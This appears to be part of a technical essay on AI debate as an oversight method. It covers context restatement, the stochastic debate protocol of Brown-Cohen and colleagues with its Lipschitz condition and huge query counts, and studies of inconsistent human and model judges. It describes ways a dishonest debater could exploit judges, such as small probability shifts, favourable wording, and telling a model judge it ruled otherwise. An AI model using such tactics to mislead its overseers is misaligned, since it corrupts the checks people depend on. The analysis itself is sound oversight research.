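The rules of a debate could require debaters to restate each step with everything needed to judge it. This can take the judge little time. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps of 30 words each, and every step needs another 200 words of definitions and premises. The argument grows from 30,000 words to 230,000, but the judge reads only the disputed step and its context, which takes about a minute at 240 words a minute. Having people check every step takes far longer. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of 200 AI-written solutions to hard mathematics problems, annotators spent over 500 hours labeling steps, or more than two and a half hours per solution.

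The judge's reading time grows quickly if the context needs explanation too. Suppose the disputed step uses three unfamiliar terms, and each has a 20-word definition that uses three more. Three levels of definitions contain 39 terms and take about three minutes to read. Five levels contain 363 terms and take half an hour. Real definitions often share terms, which reduces the total, and the debaters can stop once they reach words the judge knows. Barkallah and colleagues prove that the text needed for each check can stay the same length as a proof grows, but only if each module is short, uses few other modules, and inherits its assumptions from a short chain.

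In Ought's experiment, the amount of context needed to judge a step varied widely. Supporting quotes and rebuttals were each limited to 200 characters. In some cases, a quote of about 300 characters would have corrected the misleading impression. In others, the relevant information was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. A person can read that much in a few minutes, but would then be reading the whole source rather than judging a step in isolation.

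The debaters also have to agree on the restatement. If Alice copies earlier entries word for word, a program can check the copy, but any ambiguous words stay ambiguous. If she paraphrases, she can remove the ambiguity, but she can also slip in a stronger premise, like the one about the signs of the numbers in $S$. Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences, but they still describe faithful rewriting as difficult. In a debate, Bob could challenge the paraphrase, and cross-examination could settle the definitions before anyone knows which step he will attack.

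Bob must also be able to add context, because Alice has no reason to include facts that hurt her case. Ought suggested letting the second expert make claims instead of only choosing quotes, so that the expert could point out missing evidence. If Alice disputes such a claim, it needs support and possibly another round of debate. The judge could still rule on a single point, but only after a longer debate. All of this assumes that Bob can find the flaw.

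Restatement helps most with ambiguous words and missing quotes. It doesn't help with the caffeine doses, because each of those steps already contains all the information it needs. The judge would have to look at many steps together, or compare the conclusion with other facts about caffeine. In the bus example, Bob can add the drivers' delays to step 3, so the judge can compare three numbers instead of two. But if each side raises twenty considerations that have no common unit, a complete restatement of the last step contains most of the debate.

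## What if the judge's answers vary at random?

The one-step protocols need a single true transcript, and there isn't one if, say, three quarters of raters would call study 5 in the caffeine review flawed and the rest wouldn't. For this case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in which Alice states a probability for each judgment and the verifier can test one of her probabilities on a sample of raters. The number of human answers this protocol needs doesn't grow with the length of the task, as long as slight changes in the raters' opinions can't change the result much. But with the constants in the paper, that number is about 20 million even in the simplest case.

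### What counts as correct

A *stochastic oracle* answers each question $z$ at random. The probability of a yes, $P[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]$, is fixed for each question, and every answer is an independent draw, even if the oracle has answered the same question before.

The same instructions $M$ can now give different results on the same input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that $M$ decides a problem if it outputs yes more than two thirds of the time when the correct answer is yes, and less than one third of the time when the correct answer is no. The theorem doesn't apply if raters are so divided that the caffeine review would be positive in half of all runs.

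The probabilities can describe one person whose answers vary, so that 3/4 means this person would call the study flawed three times out of four. The correct result is then the one $M$ would usually reach if this person answered every question. The probabilities can also describe a pool of raters, so that 3/4 is the share who would call the study flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this reading in the conference version of their paper, where answering a question means picking a random person and asking them. They point out that developers who train models on human ratings already treat the ratings this way.

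Under the pool reading, the correct result is the one $M$ usually reaches when a new random rater answers each question, and it is possible that no member of the pool agrees with it. Suppose one question is whether exam scores count as learning, and a later one is whether memory tests do. Half the pool would accept only exam scores, and the other half only memory tests. If a different random rater answers each question, a quarter of the runs accept both measures and another quarter accept neither, although no single rater would give either pair of answers.

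In both readings, the answers still define what is correct. So if the share is 3/4, an honest Alice has to report 3/4, even if she knows the other quarter of the raters are right.

### Removing random errors by asking again

If answers are independent and a rater is right more often than not, a majority vote makes random errors rare. The table uses a 70 percent chance that each answer is right.

| Answers per question | 1 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
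|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority is right | 70% | 84% | 92% | 97% |

A majority vote needs many more answers when the question is close. If each answer has a 51 percent chance of being right, the vote needs about 6,800 answers to be right 95 percent of the time. If the chance is below 50 percent, adding answers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Repetition matters more in long tasks because small error rates accumulate. Suppose every clause in the 1,000-clause law is sound, but each rater has only a 99 percent chance of approving any given clause. With one rater per clause, all 1,000 answers are yes only about once in 23,000 runs, so $M$ would almost always reject a good law. With five raters per clause and a majority vote, $M$ accepts the law 99 percent of the time.

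These calculations assume the answers are independent. If someone remembers a question and repeats their earlier answer, the repeat adds no information. How much people's answers vary is an empirical question.

### How small shifts add up

In a debate, random answers give Alice a new way to cheat. She can overstate each probability by an amount too small to detect in a reasonable sample, so none of her claims is clearly false.

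Suppose a task needs 1,000 yes answers and raters are certain to say yes every time, so $M$ accepts with probability 1. If the probability of each yes drops by 1/1,000, the probability of acceptance falls to $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. In general, shifts of about $1/T$ can add up over $T$ steps to a large change in the probability of acceptance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the task. $M$ is *$K$-Lipschitz* at the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

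$$\max_x \big|P[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-P[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\big| \;\le\; K\cdot \max_z \big|P[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-P[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\big|.$$

(The paper has $<$ instead of $\le$, but the strict inequality is false when the two oracles are identical.) If no answer probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability that $M$ outputs yes changes by at most $K$ percentage points.

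The simplest case is a task that picks one of $T$ questions at random, asks it, and outputs the answer. Its probability of outputting yes is the average of the probabilities of a yes on the $T$ questions. If none of these changes by more than $\delta$, neither does their average, so $K=1$.

A task that needs $T$ yes answers is at the other extreme. It succeeds with probability $p_1p_2\cdots p_T$. If every $p_i$ is 1, lowering them all by a tiny $\delta$ lowers this product by about $T\delta$, so $K=T$. Whenever $M$ accepts, the product is above 2/3, so $K$ is still at least $2T/3$.

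Other tasks fall in between. The table gives $K$ for a single input with the stated probabilities.

| Task | $K$ |
|---|---|
| Ask one randomly chosen question | 1 |
| Take the majority of 1,000 answers, each yes with probability 0.7 | about 4 |
| Require approval of 1,000 clauses by a majority of five raters each, who approve with probability 0.99 | about 17 |
| Require approval of 1,000 clauses by one rater each, who is certain to approve | 1,000 |

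Majority votes on each clause therefore remove random errors and make the task far less sensitive to small shifts. They didn't help the single-prover protocol of Chen and colleagues, which relies on random checks, but they help in a debate because Bob can point to the false answers.

The Lipschitz condition is weaker than Chen and colleagues' related robustness condition, since it concerns slight changes in all the probabilities instead of complete changes in a few answers. If the raters' answers don't vary, an $\varepsilon$-robust task has $K$ of at most $1/\varepsilon$, but a task with a small $K$ may not be robust. For example, a review whose result depends entirely on one early judgment about what counts as learning can have $K=1$, although changing that answer reverses the result.

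Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a result that violates their condition is hardly worth computing, because any estimate of a population's opinions contains small errors that would make the result unreliable even with real data from people. Their example is whether an odd number of people in a population would say yes. Suppose all 1,000 people would say no, but each report has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The reported number of yes answers is then odd about 43 percent of the time. This argument is convincing for odd and even counts, which have little practical use, but weaker for the law, because people have good reason to care whether one clause in a thousand is disastrous. That kind of question has a large $K$.

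### The protocol, round by round

Alice can't write down an answer for each step, as she does in the transcript protocol. Suppose 20 studies found no benefit from caffeine, and a quarter of raters would call each one flawed. Alice could write "flawed" for all 20 and remove them from the review. Bob couldn't object to any single entry, since many raters would agree with it, but the chance of 20 such answers in a row is less than one in a trillion. The new protocol prevents this by having Alice commit to a probability and leaving the outcome to chance.

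Alice claims that $M$ outputs yes with probability at least 2/3. The protocol sets $d = 150K$, rounded up, and goes through the steps of $M$ in order:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is a yes, given the earlier entries it depends on. For the question of whether study 5 has a clear flaw, she says 0.75. For a mechanical step, such as adding to a count, the probability is 0 or 1.
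2. The debaters toss a coin together. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each name a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. If they are 0.82 and 0.47, the result is 0.29.
3. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, the entry is a yes. Here 0.29 is below 0.75, so the transcript records that study 5 is flawed, and the review leaves it out.
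4. Bob can abort the debate. An honest Bob makes his own estimate of the probability, and aborts if Alice's differs from it by $1/(2d)$ or more.
5. If Bob aborts over a question of judgment, the verifier puts that one question to raters $r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100$ times. Alice loses if the share of yes answers differs from her probability by $1/(4d)$ or more, and otherwise she wins.
6. If Bob never aborts, the last entry of the transcript is the verdict, and nobody asks a rater anything.

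The coin toss is fair if either debater is honest. If one number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the fractional part of their sum is also uniformly random, whatever the other number is. Cross-examination keeps the two numbers independent.

The test checks whether Alice's probability is accurate, so she can fail it even if most raters agree with the entry. If 90 percent of raters say that study 5 is flawed, she loses, because she said 75 percent. Because the test tolerates some error, debaters can choose among acceptable reports, as Holland and colleagues stress. A correct verdict therefore doesn't determine what else the judge learns from the debate.

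The Lean version, which Irving (2023) posted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, differs slightly from the paper. An outside source of randomness replaces the joint coin toss, and Bob must accept or reject Alice's probability before the toss. In the paper, he can wait to see the outcome and abort if he dislikes it. Waiting gains him little against an honest Alice, because she passes the verifier's test at least 98 percent of the time.

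### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem covers any problem that a $K$-Lipschitz $M$ decides in $T$ steps. If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If the correct answer is no, she wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob, whatever she does. The verifier makes $O(K^2)$ oracle queries, and each honest debater needs time $O(K^2\,T\log T)$.

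The proof treats Alice's stated probabilities as a second oracle, $\mathcal{O}'$. If each is off by less than $1/d$, the transcript is a normal random run of $M$ with $\mathcal{O}'$, which differs slightly from $\mathcal{O}$. By the Lipschitz condition, her errors together change the probability of the final answer by at most $K/d \le 1/150$, however many steps there are.

Suppose the answer is yes and Alice is honest. She estimates each probability to within $1/(8d)$, and the chance that she misses this target in any round is at most 1/50. If Bob aborts, the verifier's own estimate is also within $1/(8d)$ of the truth with probability at least 49/50, in which case she passes. If he doesn't abort, her chance of a yes is nearly the same as that of $M$. Altogether she wins with probability at least

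$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{150}\right)\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^2 \approx 0.63.$$

Now suppose the answer is no and Alice cheats. If she misstates a probability by $3/(4d)$ or more, Bob almost certainly notices and the verifier almost certainly confirms it, so she wins with probability below 1/25. Smaller misstatements may escape Bob, but they can gain her only 1/150 in total. After adding the remaining chances of sampling errors, the proof limits her probability of winning to

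$$\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{150}+\tfrac{1}{25}+\tfrac{1}{50}=\tfrac{2}{5}.$$

If the same question comes up twice, Alice could state a slightly high probability the first time and a slightly low one the second, and no single oracle $\mathcal{O}'$ would match both. A safe definition of $K$ therefore has to let the probabilities shift separately in each round. In the Lean code, Alice, Bob and the verifier receive the whole transcript so far at every step, so each question is new. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's description in the Lean software directory Reservoir, says that the computer-checked theorem uses a somewhat different Lipschitz condition that makes the result slightly stronger. The theorem covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not other computing time or memory.

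The accuracy of $M$ limits how often an honest debater can win, which helps explain a winning probability as low as 3/5. An undisputed debate is a single random run of $M$, and even a perfect run may give the correct answer only slightly more than two thirds of the time. Repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. If the honest side wins each debate with probability 3/5, it wins the majority of 101 debates about 98 percent of the time.

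### Twenty million answers

For $K=1$, the protocol sets $d=150$. Alice's probability must then be within 1/600 of the share that the verifier finds, or about 0.17 percentage points. If she says that 75 percent of raters would call study 5 flawed, she wins the test only if the sample gives a figure between about 74.8 and 75.2 percent. The number of answers the verifier collects is

$$r = 192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 19.9\text{ million}.$$

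All of these answers address one question about one study. With the same number of answers, a developer could ask almost 50,000 raters about each of 400 caffeine studies. The number of answers needed also grows with the square of $K$. For the law with five raters per clause, where $K$ is about 17, the test would take almost six billion answers, compared with 5,000 for asking about every clause directly.

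Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants. They note that the constants in the Lean version differ, and advise readers to trust those if in doubt. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, would cut the 19.9 million answers to about 3.3 million with no other change to the protocol. But even with a better proof, high precision would still require many answers. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error of a sample of $N$ answers is $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, so a standard error of 1/600 alone takes 90,000 answers. A reliable test at that tolerance needs many more, because samples are often off by a full standard error.

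A looser tolerance would help more. Suppose $d$ is 20 instead of 150, still with $K=1$. The verifier then allows a difference of 1.25 percentage points, and by Hoeffding's inequality the test needs about 59,000 answers. The same proof gives the honest side at least a 55 percent chance of winning. With this smaller margin, developers would have to repeat the debate more often to get a reliable verdict.

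If the raters form a small, fixed pool, say 200 people with settled opinions, the verifier can ask each of them once and learn the exact share who would call the study flawed. This takes 200 answers instead of millions, but it makes Alice's task harder. Each rater accounts for half a percentage point, more than the original tolerance of 1/600, so if 150 of the 200 would call the study flawed, she has to predict exactly 150. Asking each rater once doesn't work under the other reading of the oracle, where a single person would have to give fresh answers to the same question over and over.

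The debaters need to be very accurate in any case. With $K=1$, the proof requires an honest Alice to know each probability to within 1/1,200. She does this by sampling her own simulation of the raters about 50 million times per step in a 1,000-step task. Sampling can reduce the random error in her estimate, but it can't correct small errors in how the simulation models the raters.

Most debates between honest players would need no human answers, because the verifier consults raters only after an abort, and an honest Bob wrongly aborts against an honest Alice in at most about 2 percent of debates. Aborts could be much more common early in training, when debaters still make false claims and false accusations. The theorem gives no estimate of how many debates training would take.

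In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs only $O(1)$ queries to human judgment for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve in time $T$. They leave out $K$, which can be as large as $T$. Under the full theorem, the number of queries is constant only for a family of tasks in which $K$ stays fixed while $T$ grows. There, checking one disputed judgment takes the same number of answers whether the task has a thousand steps or a trillion. Since $M$ never makes more than $T$ queries, the protocol saves human work over a single direct run only when $T$ exceeds $r$, which with the paper's constants means more than 20 million judgments in a single task.

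## Do people give consistent answers to the same question?

Oracle models assume that a rater who sees a question twice will give the same answer, or at least have the same chance of saying yes. In the most direct test, which used questions that had divided earlier raters, people changed about a quarter of their answers within two weeks. An oracle with fixed answers is therefore a poor model of people on such questions. A stochastic oracle fits better, but it assumes that repeated answers are independent and that the probability of a yes stays the same, and there are reasons to doubt both.

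### Four claims about raters

The models rely on different combinations of four claims:

- *Repeatability*: the same person gives the same answer when asked again.
- *Agreement*: different people give the same answer.
- *Invariance*: the answer doesn't depend on wording, on the order of the options, or on what the rater saw earlier.
- *Independence*: if the chance of a yes is known, one answer gives no information about the next.

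| Model of the judge | Repeatability | Agreement | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle with fixed answers | needed | needed if several raters answer | irrelevant, since answers never vary |
| Stochastic oracle, one rater | not needed | not needed | needed between repeated answers |
| Stochastic oracle, pool of raters | not needed | not needed | needed between randomly drawn raters |

All three models require some consistency, because the oracle's answer, or its probability, depends only on the text of the question. Alice often chooses that text, so if two phrasings with the same meaning get different answers, she can use the one that helps her, and the "correct" result then depends on her choice.

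### The same person, asked again

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie et al. (2025) had crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four language tasks, then relabel the same items two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds. The entailment task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, is the closest to judging a step in a debate.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
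|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

These figures probably understate how consistent people are on ordinary questions, because the researchers picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Still, 74 percent is not high, since someone who answered a two-option question by tossing a coin would match their earlier answer half the time. If a rater had a 74 percent chance of repeating each judgment in the eight-study caffeine review, they would reproduce all eight about 9 percent of the time. The one-step protocols assume that a judge always gives the same answer to the same question.

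People are also inconsistent when they judge AI output. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two AI responses to their own past queries, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. These were questions of preference, whereas a rater in a debate would often check something more factual.

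Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers suggest that people often have no real opinion about such content but answer because the task requires it. They trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated little with their own answers at another time.

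Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Shvets measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the segment boundaries, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. However, the study covered only one reader, and interpreting a myth has a less definite answer than checking a calculation.

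Researchers rarely measure whether annotators give the same answer when they see the same item again. *Consistency is Key* found only 56 papers that reported this, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics, and some of those 56 repeated the items within a single session. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had measured it.

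### Disagreement that more raters don't remove

Agreement between people varies with the task. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large datasets in which several people compared the same AI responses. Leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

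Most of this disagreement was about style or unclear requests. Among the disagreements the researchers analyzed, response length played a part in 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14 and 24 percent. A debate could avoid some of these disputes by asking whether a statement is true instead of which answer is better.

At the other extreme, nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) scored 300 AI responses with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of annotators. User experience specialists in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reached an average kappa of 0.72. The physicists who graded AI-written solutions agreed much more often on whether there was an error than on where it was. So a single figure for human agreement would mean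 little without a description of the question people were asked.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is just noise around one right answer, which more raters would reveal. For each of 500 pairs of short sentences, they asked 50 people how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and unusable items, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

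For each pair, they fitted the ratings with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. If people differed only by noise around a shared answer, one curve should be enough. It was for most pairs, but about 20 percent had a substantial second group of ratings. For example, some people thought that "swatting" something implies using force, and others didn't. Adding raters wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement, because both groups would grow.

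*BRIGHTER* (2025), which presents a collection of texts labeled for emotion, explains that the pooled answer becomes more repeatable with more raters. But a large minority of raters can still disagree with a stable majority verdict.

Giving people more context may not make their answers more consistent. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, whole sentences, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences, and 0.56 with the added paragraph. Restating each step of a debate with its context, as has been proposed, could therefore increase disagreement, since a longer passage gives readers more to interpret differently. But the variance may also have risen because longer passages are more tiring to read, and the researchers call the result exploratory. They also added surrounding text,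 whereas a debater would add the definition or premise that the step needs.

### Seventy out of a hundred

Suppose a verifier asks 100 raters whether study 5 has a clear flaw, and 70 say yes. All 100 might be undecided, each with a 70 percent chance of saying yes, or 70 might be certain that the flaw is clear and 30 certain that it isn't. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) similarly distinguishes between splits that can reflect one uncertain inference and those that can reflect several definite ones.

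One round of answers can't distinguish these cases, but a second round can, provided people don't just repeat what they remember.

| | 100 undecided people | 70 settled on yes, 30 on no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes answers in the second round | usually 61 to 79 | 70 |
| People who change their answer | about 42 | 0 |
| Chance that two different people agree | 58% | 58% |
| Majority of 21 answers from one person | yes about 97% of the time | always yes for 70 people, always no for 30 |

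In the undecided group, about 21 of the 70 people who said yes switch to no, and about 21 of the 30 who said no switch to yes. About 42 people change their answers, but the total number of yeses barely changes. Asking ten people again would usually be enough to tell the groups apart, because the chance that ten undecided people would all give the same answers as before is less than 1 in 200.

In a debate, Alice might state a probability of 0.7. In the undecided group, this is correct for every member, so the verifier can test it by asking one person many times. In the settled group, it is correct for the pool but wrong for each member. If the verifier asked one rater repeatedly, the share of yes answers would be 0 or 100 percent, and Alice would lose despite describing the pool accurately. The verifier therefore has to draw a new rater at random for each query, and from the pool Alice had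 in mind, since another group of settled people might divide 60 to 40.

Real groups seem to be partly undecided and partly settled. Abercrombie et al. found that people disagreed with others 33.3 percent of the time and with themselves 25.8 percent of the time. These figures would be equal in an undecided group, while people in a settled group would never disagree with themselves. By this measure, roughly three quarters of the disagreement comes from individuals changing their answers, and the rest from lasting differences between people. Some of the changes could be lapses of attention rather than real indecision.

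*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reaches a different conclusion. Its annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but they chose a single label in 83 percent of responses, which suggests that much of the variation came from people with clear but different opinions. This is weaker evidence than asking the same people again, because someone can pick one label without hesitation today and another in two weeks.

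People do seem to answer more consistently on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay, every rating was within one point of the original. But different annotators agreed little about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

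### Wording, order and earlier answers

People can respond differently to the same information when it is worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the well-known finding that a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. They also looked for this effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

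Wording may not explain all of this. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so there is no measure of how much the ratings would have changed if the wording had stayed the same. The two reactor prompts also differ slightly in content, because one asks for a rapid increase in reactivity and the other for maximum power output.

The order of options can affect people's choices even when the options are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an older experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position. A protocol can randomize the order, which turns this effect into random variation that a stochastic oracle allows. Randomizing the wording is harder if a debater writes the text, because every paraphrase has to preserve the meaning.

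Wu's own experiment tested whether people notice when someone replaces their answer. Fifty annotators chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The annotators noticed only 9 percent of these swaps. This suggests that a rater's written explanation is weak evidence of why they gave a verdict, since many people justified a choice they hadn't made. It doesn't show that they would have chosen differently if asked again.

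Wu cites earlier research which found that such false choices can influence later ones. If one answer affects the next, repeated answers from the same person aren't independent. People's standards can also drift. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time. Their second ratings correlated at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first ratings, but at 0.68 with each other. They had apparently moved toward a common standard, so neither had a fixed probability of giving a particular answer.

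Even a slight dependence would be a serious problem for the stochastic protocol. Suppose any two of the verifier's $N$ answers have a correlation of $c$, perhaps because all the raters read the same instructions or news that day. If the true share of yes answers is $p$, the standard error of the sample is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1+(N-1)c\big)}.$$

As $N$ grows, the standard error approaches $\sqrt{c\,p(1-p)}$ instead of zero. With $p=0.75$ and a correlation of only 0.01, it never falls below about 4.3 percentage points. The simplest version of the protocol allows a difference of only 0.17 points, so an honest Alice would usually fail the test, even with 20 million answers. The correlation would have to be thousands of times smaller for the sample to be precise enough.

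### Language models as judges

A developer can keep the same version of a model judge, repeat a question exactly, and start each query without any record of earlier ones. This removes the effects of memory and fatigue, but models still change their verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several models as judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of cases.

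*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that model judges agreed with themselves 86 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.0. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, or the prompt changed the judgments. Different models agreed with each other only 76 percent of the time. In the study of Sumerian myths, models were more consistent than the expert, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85 for the labels. But this comparison favors the models, because they repeated the task almost immediately and the expert repeated it months later.

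Averages can hide this variation, but a debate depends on individual verdicts. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of models for the German public sector, one model judged the same 200 items per task ten times. The average scores were stable enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to separate models with similar scores.

Repeating a question also doesn't remove a preference for whichever answer comes first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that this preference could distort even the majority verdict over many runs. A developer can show the answers in both orders and average the scores, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did with its model judges.

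The same model can also judge differently under slightly different instructions. In the user-experience study, GPT-5.4 was too willing to approve recommendations. Adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgments raised its agreement with the majority of human raters from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. A newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59. Developers who can compare a judge with people can use such changes in instructions to improve it.

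A debater could also mislead the judge by telling it that it had already ruled the other way. Wu tried something similar on fifteen models, most of them now old. After each model had chosen a response, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 percent. Some models accepted it much more often when the record of their first choice included no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. In a separate test, explicit social pressure made most models abandon their stated preference. A judge that never sees claims about its earlier verdicts would avoid the problem.

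Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 94 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80 percent when they all make the same errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports 76 percent agreement between models, but we would also need to know their accuracy to tell which case is closer to reality. With two possible verdicts and 80 percent accuracy, two judges with independent errors would agree 68 percent of the time. Agreement of 76 percent would mean both were wrong in 8 percent of cases, twice the 4 percent expected with independent errors.

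There is some direct evidence that models share biases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, both a general-purpose model judge and specialized reward models preferred personalized responses much more often than the users did. A panel of these models would probably have had the same bias. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that model judges also tend to name a clear winner when people are divided, so their verdicts don't show that the question is contested.

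### What could make answers more consistent?

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists seven questions for experiments: how well people judge by default, whether good judges can be identified, whether their skill carries over to new subjects, whether training improves it, which questions people answer best, which limits on debate make judging easier, and whether groups do better than individuals. Several years later, most remain open. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that builds on the list, still includes the question of whether confidence ratings, pooled answers, discussion and more time to reflect would improve training. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the cognitive and social properties of human judgments "strikingly under-examined".

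There is some support for weighting judgments by the rater's confidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response "much better" preferred it again 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only strong preferences to train and test their model. The retest covered only 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, and even strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time. Dropping weak preferences would also have removed 29 of the 75 judgments. A developer can drop an uncertain comparison from a dataset, but a debate that has narrowed to one step needs a ruling on that step. The "I don't know" answer in Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2024 model could at least keep raters from inventing an opinion.

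**Selecting consistent raters** could change the verdicts as well as make them more stable. In PluriHarms, people with below-median inconsistency rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than everyone else. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce better-trained models. A developer would have to repeat questions to find consistent raters, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference in consistency.

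The evidence that **training** helps is better in a neighboring field, forecasting. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports that brief instruction in probability improved people's forecasts of world events for a year or more. Forecasters can learn from outcomes, which show who was right. It is unclear whether similar training would make raters more consistent on questions without a known answer, and the case of the expert who labeled the myths gives reason to doubt it.

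Choosing stable questions would suit debate well, since debaters can often divide an argument in several ways, but stable questions are hard to recognize in advance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of texts and found that only length was significantly associated with human disagreement. People disagreed more about longer texts. Abercrombie et al. asked two researchers to label each item as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. The labels didn't explain which items people answered consistently, and the two researchers often disagreed about which label to use.

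Some causes of disagreement may be easier to fix than others. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined 300 annotations of how neighboring passages of text relate to each other and attributed 31 percent to inherent ambiguity. Another cause was missing context, which a debater could supply.

Group discussion makes raters' answers less independent, but lets them correct each other's mistakes. AISI notes that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy, but asks whether it would do so for the ratings that train AI systems. AISI also calls for experiments on how small changes to the inputs affect oversight protocols with human participants. A developer could start by asking the same raters about some disputed steps twice, several weeks apart and in different words. Repeating some questions exactly would show how much of the change in answers was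 due to the wording.

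## What if the judge makes systematic errors?

A judge can consistently give the same wrong answer. Collecting more answers removes random, independent errors, but not a mistake that most raters share. One proposed debate rule tolerates some shared mistakes by letting a debater overrule a limited share of the judge's answers. The rule depends on a bound on how often the judge is wrong. That bound is hard to establish for the questions that debates produce, and newer protocols don't remove this difficulty.

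### Why more raters don't help

Suppose raters are wrong 30 percent of the time. Each rater might have an independent 30 percent chance of misjudging any question. Or 30 percent of the questions might touch on a misconception that all raters share, and they all get the rest right.

| Raters per question | Wrong majorities if errors are independent | Wrong majorities if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
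| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 30% |
| 101 | 0.0013% | 30% |

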